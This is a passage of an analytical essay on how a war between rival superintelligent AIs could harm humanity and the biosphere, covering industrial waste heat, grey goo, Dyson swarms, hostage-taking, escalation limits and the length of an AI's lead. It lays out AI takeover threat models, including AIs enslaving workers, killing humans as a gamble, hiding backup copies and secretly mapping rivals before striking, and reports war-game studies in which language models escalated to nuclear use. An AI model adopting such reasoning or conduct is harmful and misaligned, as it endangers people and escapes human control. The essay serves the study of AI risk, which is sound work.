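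The last row of the table is misleading because the formula assumes that a hotter planet always radiates more heat, which isn't true once the air contains enough steam. The heat that escapes to space then comes from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature barely changes however hot the ground gets. If the planet takes in more heat than this layer can radiate, it keeps warming and the oceans evaporate. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) estimates that the surface would stop warming only at about 1,400 kelvin, which would kill everything.

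Estimates put the runaway greenhouse limit at around 300 watts of absorbed sunlight per square metre, compared with the 240 that the Earth absorbs now. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model and found no stable climate once sunlight was about 10% stronger than today. The threshold is 6% in simpler models, according to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019). But *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) cites a result in which even the milder "moist greenhouse", where a planet slowly loses its water to space, began only when sunlight was 19% stronger.

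All these models vary the sunlight, but the source of the heat makes little difference. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated from inside by tides, counts internal heat towards the limit just as it counts absorbed sunlight. Industrial heat would therefore probably start a runaway once it reached between 10% and 25% of absorbed sunlight. Reaching that level would take nine to eleven doublings of today's industrial heat, so an expansion large enough to kill most complex life would be at most a doubling or two short of one that could boil the oceans.

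### How the oceans slow the warming

Water stores so much heat that, on Sloan's figures, 10% extra heat would take about 15 years to warm the whole ocean by 1 °C, even if none of it escaped to space. But currents take centuries to carry heat to the bottom, so the surface would warm sooner. The top 100 metres, which hold less than 3% of the water, could warm by about 2 °C in the first year. Land, where most of the machines would be, would warm even faster.

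So the damage depends on how long industry runs as well as how large it gets. If energy use doubled every month, industry would reach the 10% level before it had released enough heat to warm even the top 100 metres of the sea by half a degree. If industry then shut down, most marine life would survive, though people and animals near the factories might not.

Evaporating the oceans would take much longer, because it requires roughly 3 × 10²⁷ joules. If industry added as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, this would take about a thousand years, allowing for the heat the planet could still radiate. If the industry stopped early in that period, the Earth would probably cool again, because sunlight alone would be below the runaway limit. Industrial heat could therefore sterilise the planet only if the machines kept running for centuries after the main fighting, either under the winner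 or during a lasting stalemate.

### Would combatants ever produce that much heat?

Fossil fuels could sustain this for little more than a month at the 10% level, because the known reserves contain roughly 4 × 10²² joules.

Solar panels on the ground heat the planet less, because they mostly use sunlight it would have absorbed anyway. The extra warming comes from light the land used to reflect. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering all land with perfectly black panels would cause between 8 and 9 °C of warming before feedbacks. This is probably too high, because clouds do much of the reflecting and the panels wouldn't remove them. By Binder's figures, panels on all the world's land would supply only 6,000 terawatts, or 5% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. To reach the higher levels, rivals would need fusion, very large numbers of fission reactors, or power beamed down from space.

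Heat is also a problem for machines. Ordinary chips start to fail at around 100 °C, and cooling them takes more energy as the air gets hotter. An AI would therefore want to stop the warming eventually, but perhaps not until the warming had passed 20 °C. Each rival would get all the power from its own reactors but share the warming with its enemy, so even an AI that wanted less warming might keep adding to it.

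### Machines that consume living things

Some writers have worried that microscopic robots could destroy the biosphere more directly, by turning living matter into copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of this in the 1980s, and it became known as "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000), was the first serious attempt to calculate how fast it could happen.

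Freitas imagined a robot of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds. With enough energy and release sites, its descendants could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. But he estimated that building each kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules of heat. By the time the robots weighed a thousandth of a per cent as much as all living things, they would have to slow down to keep the planet from overheating. If they warmed it by only 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to finish. If the average temperature could rise to 27 °C, the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

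These times are probably too long. Freitas assumed that living things contain 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon, twice the more recent estimate by Bar-On and colleagues, and halving the carbon roughly halves the time. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the computer scientist Finney (2000) objected that the 20-month figure makes sense only if the robots are trying to stay hidden, which they would have no reason to do after consuming New York. He also noted that plants already release only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. Robots that needed 10 megajoules per kilogram could finish in about three weeks instead of seven months.

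Freitas argued that careful monitoring would detect the robots early in every scenario he examined, leaving time to respond. Finney replied that detecting the robots would not necessarily stop them. Freitas's defence would use about 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney thought grey goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone could build such a system. In a war between AIs, the only parties able to build the defence might use it just to protect their own hardware.

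The airborne version would be faster. Freitas calculated that solar-powered robots made from the carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen in the air could block out the Sun in about two days. Only three and a half hours would pass between a detectable 1% dimming and darkness. He proposed sweeping the robots up with fine nets dropped from a million sites. In a reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) doubted that military robots would wait passively for the nets. He also argued that much stronger aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons would arrive first, so people would have to survive those before grey goo became a danger.

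Nobody has built anything like these robots, and bacteria, the fastest natural replicators, can digest only certain kinds of food. A combatant would also gain little by eating the biosphere when fossil fuels are easier to use. The airborne robots would have a clearer military use. Like soot, they would deprive a solar-powered rival of energy, and plants would die as a side effect.

### Loss of sunlight

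A Dyson sphere is a shell, or more realistically a swarm of collectors, that captures most of a star's light. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says the biosphere would freeze if an AI built one around the Sun. The Earth would go dark, but it might not freeze, because the energy the swarm collects has to come out again as heat. If the swarm were closer to the Sun than the Earth is, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use. If the swarm surrounded the Earth as well, the heat would cook it. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) puts the temperature of a full sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun at about 400 kelvin. The Earth would freeze if the AI beamed the energy elsewhere or took the Sun apart.

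Partial shading could also be enough. By the formula in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), collectors in random orbits block about 5% of the starlight if their total area is 5% of the area of a sphere at their distance. In a climate model described in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), the Earth tips into a "snowball" state, with ice spreading over the oceans, when it loses 10 to 20 watts per square metre, or 4% to 8% of the sunlight it absorbs. A shade that reflected this much light away could eventually freeze the planet.

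A swarm that large would take a long time to build. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about forty times to reach five per cent of the Sun's output, but only nine times to produce dangerous waste heat. Christiano similarly argued in his reply to Soares that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is much more important than a Dyson sphere. An AI that wanted to spare the Earth could also leave a gap in the swarm and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

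Rivals might darken the Earth much earlier to cool it. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles and sunshades in space as ways to offset waste heat. If industry added heat equal to half the absorbed sunlight, an AI would have to block about half the sunlight to keep the temperature steady. If the added heat equaled all the absorbed sunlight, the AI would have to block nearly all of it. The temperature would still suit the machines, but it would be too dark for any plant to grow.

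Darkness alone would not sterilise the Earth. Sloan and colleagues argue that life around volcanic vents on the sea floor could continue for billions of years even if the planet drifted away from the Sun.

### Changes to the air

Machines can work in air that would kill people, because they do not need oxygen and simple shielding could protect them from dust, acid fumes or strong ultraviolet light. An AI's factories could therefore keep running while their waste gases destroyed the ozone layer or poisoned whole regions.

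Using up the oxygen is much harder. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would consume only 0.5% of the oxygen. Smelting would not use it up either, because most metal ores already contain oxygen and release it when a factory extracts the metal.

Carbon dioxide is a more realistic danger. A race to burn all available coal could cause enough warming for a mass extinction, although Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide alone probably cannot cause a full runaway greenhouse effect. They cannot rule it out, because scientists poorly understand how clouds and air currents would behave in such a hot, steamy atmosphere. Greenhouse gases would also add to the danger from waste heat, because less industrial heat would be needed to reach a given temperature.

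### How people and the biosphere could have different fates

People could die out while most of nature survived. A human pathogen might infect no other species. After a nuclear winter, many plants could regrow from seeds and roots, and some animals would find enough to eat, but billions of people could not survive several years without a harvest. Many wild species might do better without hunting, farming and roads.

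Humanity could survive the destruction of the biosphere if an AI cared about people but not nature, and kept them in shelters or as computer copies while the oceans boiled. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts copies as survivors only if the people concerned would accept this on reflection.

Shelters would use little of a large industry's power. Eight billion people consume food energy at a rate of about 0.9 terawatts. If growing that food under lamps takes a hundred times as much electricity, feeding everyone would require about 90 terawatts. That is several times the power humanity uses today, but less than 1% of the power of an industry at the 10% heat level. Feeding a million people in a shelter would take only about 11 gigawatts, the output of about eleven large power stations.

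Such a shelter would have to exist before the climate became deadly, and someone would have to maintain it for as long as the surface stayed hot or dark. People could not build and maintain one at that scale themselves, so their survival would depend entirely on an AI. The fish, insects and forests outside would be lost unless the AI had also saved some of them, perhaps as frozen seeds and cells. A few preserved species would not recreate an ocean or a rainforest, because each species depends on thousands of others.

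### What each act of war could reach

Attacks on power grids or nuclear strikes on cities could bring down civilisation, but with current arsenals, neither would be likely to destroy most complex life. Pathogens come closer to causing human extinction, but would leave most wild species unharmed.

A diverted asteroid could do as much damage as the Chicxulub impact, but it would be a poor weapon. An AI would need years to steer a ten-kilometre rock towards the Earth, its rival would probably see it coming, and the impact would damage both sides' hardware. Self-replicating robots, if anyone can build them, might do as much harm more quickly.

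Industrial growth is the most credible way a war could destroy most complex life, because the rivals would not need an exotic weapon or any wish to harm nature. Industry would have to double about nine times, draw on energy sources beyond fossil fuels and ground-based solar power, and run at high output for several years. A war that ended before then would leave the biosphere damaged but alive. To kill all life, industry's heat would have to last for centuries, long enough to evaporate the oceans and then kill the microbes in the rock beneath them.

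## Would the combatants have reason to spare humans?

Robock and Toon argued in *Self-Assured Destruction* (2012) that a successful nuclear first strike would be suicidal even if nobody fired back, because smoke from the burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests and could starve its people. A state that holds back for this reason, rather than because it fears retaliation, practises self-deterrence. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter had spurred him to seek arms cuts. But nuclear states still own about 12,000 warheads, and because they also fear retaliation, we can't tell how much of their restraint comes from worry about the climate.

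AIs have less to fear from a ruined planet than humans do, since they need neither food nor air. Even a selfish AI might avoid blocking the sunlight to its solar panels or overheating its chips, but it would have no selfish reason to protect the ozone layer, crops or public health unless it still needed people who depended on them.

### While AIs still need workers

At first an AI would need many people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the power stations that supply its data centres, and they make the spare parts. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculations, lasts about five to seven years, and replacing it takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step, and much of what they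 know is only in their engineers' heads.

A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, and that an AI learning to make chips would be far easier to notice than one lying about its goals. A superintelligence could also persuade or force the workers to cooperate, but it would have to win over specialists in many countries at once. Turchin and Denkenberger think a few people might be enough. They imagine a young AI enslaving a small group, perhaps with a virus that infects the brain, until it has machines to replace them.

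A reader of the blog post complained that it leaves out the AI's perspective and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as hoarding chips and spare parts or using older chips that are easier to produce.

War further weakens the argument that an AI would spare humans because it needs their labor. An AI that was fighting openly, or automating arms factories at a government's request, could practice running machines without people and would not have to hide it. It might also take a greater risk to defeat a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of winning if it spares everyone. A certain weapon would raise this to 60% but kill its human workers, leaving it a 40% chance of keeping its machines running without them. Its chance of both winning and surviving would then be 24%, slightly better than the 20% it had without the weapon. An AI with no rival would gain nothing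 from using the weapon and would have a 60% chance of destroying itself.

An AI's dependence on human workers also protects some people much better than others. The few million workers it could not do without need food, medicine and transport, so it would have to keep many more people alive to support them. All these people together could still be a small part of humanity. The AI could supply a few guarded regions and let the rest of the world go hungry. It would need farmland to feed its workers but hardly any wild nature.

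An AI would stop depending on humans once it had its own supply chain and had tested it from the mines to the finished chips. AI Impacts gives no date for this. Robots could probably take over repairs at data centres and power stations fairly early, while advanced chip-making would probably be among the last jobs they took over. The handover could take several years if robots stay as scarce as Binder expects.

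An AI could survive a short war without people before it became fully independent of them. If its chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, only a sixth of them wear out in the first year. Power would be a more urgent problem than chips, because a grid without staff could fail within days. An AI with robots to run its own power plants could therefore risk losing its human chip-makers long before it could make chips without them.

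### When only one side cares about people

An AI that values humans could shelter them, develop vaccines, keep its hardware away from cities and choose its targets carefully. It might also get more help from people, which would matter early on. But each of these protections takes resources or time, and a rival that skips them grows faster.

If one AI cares about humans, its rival can hold them hostage. Turchin and Denkenberger's indifferent AI, which threatens to release a deadly virus, can demand almost as much as its opponent would concede to save everyone. The opponent might do better if it could convincingly commit to never giving in. Evidence from human kidnappings supports such a policy. Brandt, George and Sandler estimated in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016) that successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.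 But a government that refuses to concede may lose a few citizens, whereas an AI that refused could lose all of humanity the first time its rival was not bluffing.

The hostage-taker also has a reason to keep people alive, since it loses its bargaining power if it kills them. It would probably harm some of them to prove it was serious. The greatest danger might come near the end of the war, when the side that cared about humans had nothing left to offer or was about to win anyway.

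An AI that cares about humans might still make such threats itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a benevolent AI that builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless everyone submits. Even if the threat worked only once in a hundred times and the AI killed everyone the other 99, the AI would consider it worthwhile if it judged victory to be more than 99 times as good as human extinction would be bad. An AI that hoped to fill other galaxies with happy people could easily believe this. People alive today would be safer with an AI that cared about them in particular than with one that wanted to maximize human happiness.

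Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that builds a more powerful successor faces the same problem as the people who built the first AI. Even an AI that is indifferent to humans may spare them if it expects its successor to treat it as it treated humans. This protection seems weak. The successor would know that its maker had acted out of self-interest, and would have no clear reason to copy it. An AI losing a war would also worry more about its present enemy than about a future successor.

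### Could rivals protect us by blocking each other?

Rivalry between AIs might protect humans even if the AIs can't be relied on to care about them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that humans would be safer with several AIs than with one. A lone AI could exterminate humanity whenever it liked. If there were several, some might think that human extinction would help their opponents more than themselves, and would step in to prevent it. The AIs would also deal with each other before they dealt with humans.

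The argument assumes that an extermination is easier to stop than to start. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of attempting one, and each rival has an independent 30% chance of stopping it. The risk of extinction is 5% with one AI, about 7% with two and about 6% with five, because each additional AI is a potential attacker as well as a potential defender. If each rival could stop an attempt half the time, the risk would be just under 5% with two AIs and less than 2% with five. These numbers are invented, but they show that Wu's conclusion depends on good defences and a fairly large number of AIs.

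Turchin and Denkenberger expect many AIs to merge or form alliances until two blocs remain, much as many countries end up with two main political parties. They call the resulting cold war only semi-stable, because each side would keep hoping to win and the US-Soviet Cold War had many near misses.

Blocking would also do little about collateral harm. If people were starving because two AIs had wrecked the power grid, neither AI would be trying to exterminate them, so the other would have nothing to block. Each AI would repair the grid only if it needed the grid more than its enemy did. Humans would also be living on the battlefield, unlike the fisherman in the proverb, who stands safely outside the fight.

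Wu also considers a better case, in which humans and AIs agree in advance to punish any AI that breaks certain rules. This could also protect bystanders if the rules covered them and the enforcers were stronger than the offender. But an AI about to lose everything would have little to fear from further punishment.

### Lines that both sides can see

Enemies sometimes hold back from the worst weapons or targets even though no authority rules over both. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem. The table gives one side's payoffs in his example, and the other side's are symmetric.

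| | Rival fights a limited war | Rival fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, a limited war is worth 0.4q to it on average, and a total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). The limited war is better only if q is greater than one half.

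A bigger reward for striking first makes restraint much harder to justify. If total war against a rival that held back were worth 0.39 instead of 0.3, an AI would have to be about 91% sure of the rival's restraint to hold back itself. If it were worth more than 0.4, even certainty would not be enough.

Two sides can become this confident without an agreement if there is an obvious line to stop at. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. When people win a prize for silently picking the same positive number, many pick 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can be a focal point. A rule against all poison gas is easier to keep than one that allows a little, because nobody can tell how much counts as "a little".

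During the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas and never used it against each other's troops or cities, but their restraint about bombing cities broke down in 1940. German aircraft bombed central London on 24 August, apparently by mistake, British bombers hit Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London on purpose.

Goldstein argues that many of these lines would be missing in a war between humans and AIs, because an obvious line usually requires the two sides to have similar things that each could attack in return. AIs may have no civilians, cities or land of their own, and a biological weapon that terrifies people may do nothing to AIs. Their data centres may stand inside human cities. One of his proposed remedies is to give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

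Two AIs would be much more alike. Both would have data centres, power plants and factories to lose, so they could easily develop a rule against attacking, say, each other's reactors. Humans would benefit from such rules only by luck. A rule against hitting cities would protect people much better, but if neither AI cared about cities, neither would lose anything if the other broke the rule.

A rule against fighting on the Earth would have a clear boundary, since the edge of the atmosphere is about as obvious as a coastline. But early in the conflict, almost everything either AI owned would be on the Earth, so obeying the rule would mean not fighting at all. The Antarctic Treaty has kept armies from fighting over a whole continent since 1961, but no country keeps its capital or main factories there. The rule would become realistic only once both AIs had enough industry in space to fight without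 using the Earth.

Both would also need a reason to punish violations. One AI might care about the Earth's inhabitants, or both might still own valuable equipment on the surface. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a published "price list" for acts of war. Goldstein adapts the idea to AIs by matching each human city with a group of AI computers. An AI that cared about people could announce that whoever burned a city would lose a particular data centre. The threat would have to be believable, and the loss would have to outweigh the attacker's gain.

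Even then, the line would work better against some harms than others. Everybody would notice a nuclear explosion, and the difference between none and one is clear. Heat from industry is the harm most likely to destroy the biosphere, but it is one of the hardest to limit in this way. It builds up one power plant at a time, and no particular plant marks the point at which a rival has gone too far.

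Schelling's obvious lines matter most when enemies cannot talk or don't trust what they hear. Superintelligences might not need them, since they could negotiate a limit as complicated as they liked and monitor it closely, but talking would not solve the commitment problem.

### What language models do in simulated crises

War games played by language models offer a little direct evidence about how AIs treat such limits. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

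Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

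The table shows how often each model reached three levels of violence, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one player used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. The only exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne's paper gives the same figure for nuclear threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95% to threats, while Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) applied it to decisions to use the weapons.

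All-out war was much rarer, occurring only three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. In one case, it had ordered several strikes on military targets and explicitly avoided population centres. The accident turned this into a full nuclear exchange, so its restraint would not have protected those centres. Gemini, by contrast, openly threatened to destroy the other side's population centres.

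No model in the tournament ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. After nuclear threats and strikes, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The effect of deadlines is probably the most worrying result for a war between AIs. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. AIs in a race for industry or space would face many such deadlines, so restraint that developers saw in tests without deadlines might not last.

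There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne admits that other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The game gave leaders personality traits, such as a taste for risk, and some scenarios told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. A nuclear strike could win the game outright. All the players were models, so we don't know whether people with the same roles and rules would have been more careful. Zhao, a researcher quoted by Common Dreams, suggested that the models may not understand "stakes" as humans do. Alternatively, they may have understood that nobody would die.

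A larger study with a simpler test found that models chose nuclear options far less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% to 23%. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini was the model most likely to choose a strike, and did so only 1.9% of the time.

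The two results are closer than they look, because the later study counts single answers and Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap could come from having an opponent who hits back, a score to win or different models. The later study is not a repeat of Payne's, since it asked separate questions with no opponent.

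It also shows that the models' answers are unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Behaviour that changes with the language of the question is a poor basis for predicting what a much more capable AI would do.

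We therefore can't use these games to estimate how often superintelligences would go to war, or how many bystanders they would be willing to kill. The models are far from superintelligent, they play human leaders, and much of their reasoning probably comes from what people have written about the Cold War. The games can show that an AI that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. That is a useful warning, because a more capable AI could have the same flaw, but good behaviour in a game would be much weaker evidence of safety.

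The models used small nuclear weapons freely but nearly always stopped short of all-out war. This suggests that they treated all-out war as a limit, though a much less cautious one than the human taboo on any nuclear use. AIs that learned from the same human writing might similarly settle on the same obvious limits without negotiating. It is unknown whether they would still respect those limits after redesigning themselves many times, and a limit that allows small nuclear attacks would do little to protect the people in the areas attacked.

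## Would a short war do less damage?

Soares told Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he attributed their disagreement to different views of how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, one AI soon becomes too strong for the others to resist, and the war ends before anyone can strip the Earth to build weapons.

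Soares expects an AI with no interest in people to kill them after it has won, so he thinks a short war would only change when people die. Christiano worries more about conflict between AIs than about a lone winner, so a short war would remove much of the danger he sees. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

They also disagree about how hard it would be for the winner to control survivors. Soares argues that killing people is much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building another superintelligence. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. If that is right, the winner would save almost no energy by killing everyone.

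Soares and Yudkowsky have since written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on its website, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, argues that it makes little difference whether one AI or a group of them carries out a plan at humanity's expense. It adds that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans unless one of them already cared about us.

### How long is the lead?

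The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* starts from the simple idea that the first powerful AI will end up as the only one if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the second appears. The draft treats this as only a first thought, because the idea doesn't specify what else matters or how much.

If two AIs grow in the same way but one started L days earlier, and whatever decides the war doubles every T days, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as strong as its rival. The same calculation applies to a pause in the industrial race.

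| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.06% stronger | 0.8% stronger | 26% stronger |
| 7 days | 1.3% stronger | 18% stronger | 128 times as strong |
| 11 weeks | 16% stronger | 5.9 times as strong | No contest |

The first two leads are Turchin and Denkenberger's guesses for 1,000 and 100 competing teams. Both assume that each team is equally likely to finish on any day within a fixed period. Even then, the lead would vary a lot by chance. With 100 teams, it would be less than a day about one time in eight and more than three weeks about one time in twenty.

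Finishing dates are more likely to cluster around the middle of the period, with only a few very early or very late, than to be spread evenly as Turchin and Denkenberger assume. The first two teams to finish are among the early few, so the gap between them tends to be much longer than the gaps in the middle. If the dates follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the even spread, the first team's average lead over the second is about eleven weeks for 100 teams and about a month for 1,000.

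Turchin and Denkenberger cite two close races to support their short gaps. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers within hours of each other in 1876, and in 1969 a Soviet probe sent to bring back Moon rock crashed while the Apollo 11 astronauts were still on the surface. But people remember these races because they were close. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though spies had given it the American design.

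Gaps between today's AI systems also suggest months rather than hours. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best downloadable AI models had trailed the best private ones by 5 to 22 months on various tests. The comparison is old for this field, and the leading private laboratories may be much closer to one another.

A long lead could be decisive even if AI improves gradually. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued this by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later wrote that a key argument in the post was flawed. A problem for any such argument is that whatever speeds up progress may also shorten the lead, because the followers speed up too. A four-year lead in the 1940s might correspond to a few weeks in a world where AIs do the research.

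*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay about states armed with advanced AI, argues that a country with a large enough lead could disable other countries' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation. It adds that such an unstable period could not last long, because whoever gained this advantage would use it to secure its position. That seems plausible if the lead is very large, but a smaller lead could make the weaker powers unite. In the table, an AI 18% stronger than each of two equal rivals would be much weaker than the two together. An AI would need to be 5.9 times as strong as each rival to take on five at once.

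### Attack, defence and hidden copies

A large lead makes a war short only if the leader can attack successfully. The side that first finds a flaw in a widely used program may be able to break into thousands of machines within minutes. However, the defender can look for the same flaws and repair them, and can disconnect its most important computers. Destroying a disconnected computer takes a physical attack, which is slower, and deep bunkers or a base on the Moon would slow it further.

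The loser must also be unable to come back. A large AI model fits on a few hard drives, so a defeated AI could survive as a hidden backup. If it has 20 backups and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the attacker has only a 36% chance of finding them all. A copy without chips to run on is no immediate threat, but the winner might spend years hunting for it and, if the search failed, might try to destroy every computer that could run it.

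Human leaders have often expected a short war and been wrong. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks in 1914, and the war lasted more than four years. Russia seems to have expected Kyiv to fall within days in 2022, and more than four years later the two armies were still fighting. But Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war and won in six days.

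A superintelligence might predict much better than human military planners, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue that it could reliably calculate the losses from a war only if its opponents were much weaker. Against an equal, it would have to predict a mind as good as its own that was trying to surprise it. Human history is therefore a good reason to distrust an AI that expects to beat an equal quickly, though it can't show that a war between AIs would be long.

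### Fighting early, or in silence

A weak AI may have a reason to attack long before it is likely to win. Suppose it has no rivals today and a 2% chance of overpowering humanity, and that this chance grows by a tenth every month. The number of AIs, all equally strong, grows by a fifth every month. If the AI waits a year, its chance of overpowering humanity rises to about 6%, but it will then also have about eight rivals to beat. Its chance of final victory falls to about 0.7%, so it does better by attacking now. If its chance of overpowering humanity grew faster than the number of AIs, it would do better to wait.

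On this reasoning, the first wars would be short and badly planned, and most would fail. Each failed attack could help people by warning them to tighten their security. But these wars could also kill many people, because a weak AI with little time would use the crudest weapons within reach.

The calculation leaves out bargaining. An AI with a 2% chance of winning everything should accept any reliable offer worth more than 2% of everything. Others have a reason to make such an offer because the AI could do damage. Fighting early makes sense mainly for an AI that nobody would bargain with, or one about to be switched off.

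An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name A. Nobody describes a different kind of short war. The attacker spends a long time secretly mapping its rival's processors, networks and backups. It then destroys them all at once, perhaps within seconds, using hacked industrial robots, drones or duped humans to reach offline computers. People notice only that an advanced AI has stopped working, and they blame a technical fault.

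According to A. Nobody, defeating a rival AI would take far less physical effort than killing humanity, because an AI has a limited number of machines while people live all over the planet. If so, people could get through the war itself almost unharmed. But in this scenario, the winner then turns on humanity because people could build another rival.

The essay is openly speculative, and its scenario works best when one side is much stronger or has not noticed the other. Two equal AIs would each be looking for signs of this kind of preparation. A. Nobody also concedes that a rival might have hidden copies. The winner would then have to keep searching for them while the loser used most of its intelligence to stay hidden. In that case, the seconds of fighting would follow months of spying, and the search afterward could last years.

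### Before, during and after the fighting

A war can cause harm during preparation, fighting or the aftermath, and in a short war only the fighting has to be short.

Preparation can kill people even if no war follows. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Rival AIs could have many such accidents while testing weapons, and their factories would compete with people for electricity, fuel and land. Preparation also determines how much damage the fighting can do. Turchin and Denkenberger think that if two AIs armed heavily during a truce, an accidental war between them could be far more destructive than any nuclear war between humans. They also point out that a world war fought with nuclear weapons would now last only about half an hour. It would be that short because both sides had spent decades preparing.

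The 1991 Gulf War lasted only six weeks but had a deadly aftermath. American and allied aircraft wrecked the power stations that ran Iraq's water and sewage systems. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (1993) that the fighting directly killed about 3,500 Iraqi civilians and that the war's effects on health caused about 111,000 deaths later that year. The second figure is uncertain because trade sanctions contributed to the shortages and deaths were hard to count. But even if it were thirty times too high, the aftermath would still have killed more civilians than the fighting.

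The table compares the main kinds of damage. The durations are rough, and a continuing war could lengthen all of them.

| Harm | Time needed to cause it | How long it lasts | What would prolong it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Minutes to hours | Days to months | Lost backups or wrecked machinery |
| Grid failure | Seconds to hours | Days if the equipment survives, over a year if many large transformers do not | Attacks on repair crews and factories |
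| Soot from burning cities | Hours to days | Several years | Further fires |
| Epidemic | Hours to release a pathogen | Months to years, sometimes indefinitely | No vaccines, and hungry people on the move |
| Industrial heating | Years, or months at extreme growth rates | Years to decades in the upper ocean after the machines stop, longer in the deep sea | Machines that keep running |

Maersk's experience with NotPetya shows how quickly people can repair damage to software. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It could do this because the rest of the world still had electricity, spare computers and working aircraft. If an attack damages machinery as well as data, the repairs take as long as they would after a bombing.

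Soot and pathogens do their damage however soon the fighting stops, so a surrender an hour after their release would not help.

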